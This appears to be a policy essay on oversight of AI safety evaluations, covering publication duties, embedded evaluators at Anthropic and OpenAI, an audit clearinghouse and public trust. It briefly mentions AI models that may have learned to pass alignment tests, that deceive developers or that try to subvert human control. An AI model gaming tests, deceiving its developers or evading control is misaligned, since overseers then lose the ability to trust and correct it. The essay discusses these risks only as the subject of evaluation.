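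People's trust in even a neutral body can depend on whether their party is in power. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), people who had voted for a governing party were 15 percentage points more likely to trust the civil service than those who had not, up from ten points in 2021. Trust among governing-party voters hardly changed, while among everyone else it fell from 47% to 42%.

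### A duty to publish

AISI publishes its findings by choice. A law could require it to report by a set date on every model it tests, so that a court or parliament could act if it didn't. The law already requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to produce forecasts at least twice a year, whether or not the chancellor likes them.

A programme would need to publish its evidence as well as its conclusions, so that other researchers can disagree with its evaluators' judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Evaluators of this risk are still partly inventing the rules they apply, unlike auditors, who can check a company's accounts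 against agreed rules.

A duty to publish can also produce documents that nobody can use. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill warned that openness can give people too much unsorted information and encourage officials to write evasively. A useful duty would require the laboratory to publish the number of test runs, the safeguards in place and the results that went against its main conclusion. When secrecy is necessary, the laboratory should have to disclose that it has left something out and whether its conclusion depends on it.

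### Several evaluators, now inside the companies

If three bodies test a model, a government that wants to hide a result has to silence all of them, and a reader who distrusts one can consult another. In autumn 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do the work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

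On 15 October Anthropic announced that staff from METR, the evaluator that AISI chose to review its July incident, had begun working there with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR staff publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

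Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, though METR was free to disclose the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that METR had found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, White refused on 4 December but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

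Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November redactions were probably heavier because the subject was research methods, which are worth more to a company's rivals than most evidence about a model's misbehaviour.

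OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

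*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

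These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing capable assessors when nobody had forced it to.

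The evaluators' independence is also open to question. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison is weak on this last point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

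METR's openness about its redactions suggests that an evaluator can be honest even when it depends on a company for access. But it cannot show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic badly wanted to hide. A good test would be whether evaluators keep their access after publishing such a conclusion.

### The clearinghouse proposal

Having several evaluators can make it easier for a dangerous model to be cleared if the company chooses among them. Suppose three evaluators would each wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A company that needs only one clearance and can try each evaluator in turn has a 49% chance of getting the model cleared. The chance falls to 20% if a neutral body assigns one evaluator, and to under 1% if all three must clear the model.

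The Federation of American Scientists proposed such a neutral body on 28 September 2026. Its clearinghouse would be a federal organisation with four functions:

- It would oversee the firms that audit AI systems.
- It would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
- It would pay for audits through fees from AI companies that opt in, which would help new auditors enter the market.
- It would assign auditors to audits, so that companies could not pick their own.

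One proposal is modelled on financial auditing, in which accounting firms check public companies' books under an independent board that the government oversees. The government would not need to test models itself, so voters who distrust ministers would not have to trust a ministry's results.

Voluntary membership is a weakness, because the company with the most to hide has the most reason to stay out. Congress could fix that by making audits compulsory, but the bill would then be harder to pass. The clearinghouse would also face political pressure, as the accounting board has. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises that board, forced out the board's chair in 2021 and sought another chair's resignation in 2025, both times after the White House had changed parties.

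### Public deliberation before powers are granted

A government could consult the public before it takes a new power, such as the power to block a model. One way is a local veto, like Finland's over nuclear sites. Another is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several weekends and make recommendations.

In 2016 Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Voters agreed by 66% to 34% in 2018. In March 2024, however, they rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, by 68% and 74%. The government had changed the assembly's wording, and some supporters thought the new version was too weak. A government that consults people and then ignores part of their answer may be worse off than if it had not consulted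 them.

The OECD survey suggests why consultation might help. Among those who feel that people like them have a say in what government does, 69% trust the national government, compared with 22% of those who feel they have no say. Party loyalty explains little of this gap. Supporters of governing parties are more likely than others to feel they have a say (38% versus 25%) and to trust the government (54% versus 28%). If the two groups are the same size, these differences account for about four points of the 47-point gap.

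The gap could still reflect temperament or experience rather than the effect of being consulted. An assembly also involves only about a hundred people, so the rest of the country has to hear about it and believe it was fair. An assembly could reasonably settle what powers an AI regulator should have, but it could not meet every time a company finished a model.

### What goes with higher trust

Some of these designs would also make government look more careful, which might raise trust. Two OECD findings are relevant to a body that collects evidence about future dangers. People who think government decisions rest on the best available evidence are 6.0 percentage points more likely to trust the national government than otherwise similar people, and those who are confident that it balances the interests of present and future generations are 4.2 points more likely.

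The figures show only associations, because the OECD asked each person about trust and evidence in the same survey. Someone who already trusts the government will tend to assume that it reads the evidence. A third factor may also influence both answers. In Korea, the share of people who thought the government based its decisions on evidence rose by 11 points from 2023 to 2025, while trust rose by 14. Many Koreans had just replaced a government they disliked, and they may have judged everything the new one did more favourably. Controlling for age, education or party cannot remove the effect of a factor that the survey did not measure.

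Even if the association were entirely causal, the effect would be small. If a government persuaded another 20% of the population that it uses evidence, raising the share from the OECD average of 42% to 62%, trust would rise by only 1.2 points, at 6.0 points for each person persuaded. To learn whether publishing evidence raises trust at all, researchers would have to show AISI's reports to a random half of a sample and compare trust between the two halves.

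### The objection to insulated experts

Protecting a laboratory from ministers also protects it from voters, who cannot remove its director if they dislike its decisions. Politicians can win support by attacking its unelected officials. On this argument, insulation slowly reduces public consent and creates the distrust it was supposed to work around. The OECD's finding on having a say fits this argument, as does Jacobs and Matthews's finding that putting independent officials in charge of a budget hardly reassured taxpayers.

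The objection is much stronger against a body that can stop a product than against one that only reports. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate to independent officials only when they can set a clear goal and the public can monitor progress towards it. AI safety has no measure comparable to the inflation rate for central banks, so by Tucker's standard a government should be more cautious about giving an independent laboratory the power to ban a model than the duty to test one.

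O'Neill replies that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and to give people the means to judge whether they are, rather than aim for higher trust scores. On this view, a laboratory that is competent, honest and reliable has done its part, even though some people will still misjudge it. This answers the objection that insulation breeds distrust better than it answers the objection about consent, because even a perfectly honest laboratory needs someone with a mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear.

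The political scientist Pippa Norris argues in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) that scepticism can be healthy. A sceptic withholds trust until there is evidence and then revises the judgement, whereas a cynic disbelieves whatever the evidence. Misplaced trust in an institution can do as much harm as misplaced distrust. Norris found that trust follows performance more closely in open societies, where people can find out how their institutions are doing. On this view, a sceptical public is an asset to an AI programme, as long as people can get evidence of how the programme is doing.

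Anthropic's redactions make that difficult. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that White refused, replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets and asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, voters will still not see the evidence, but they will no longer have to rely only on METR and the company, because elected MPs will have read it and can object if it does not support the conclusions.
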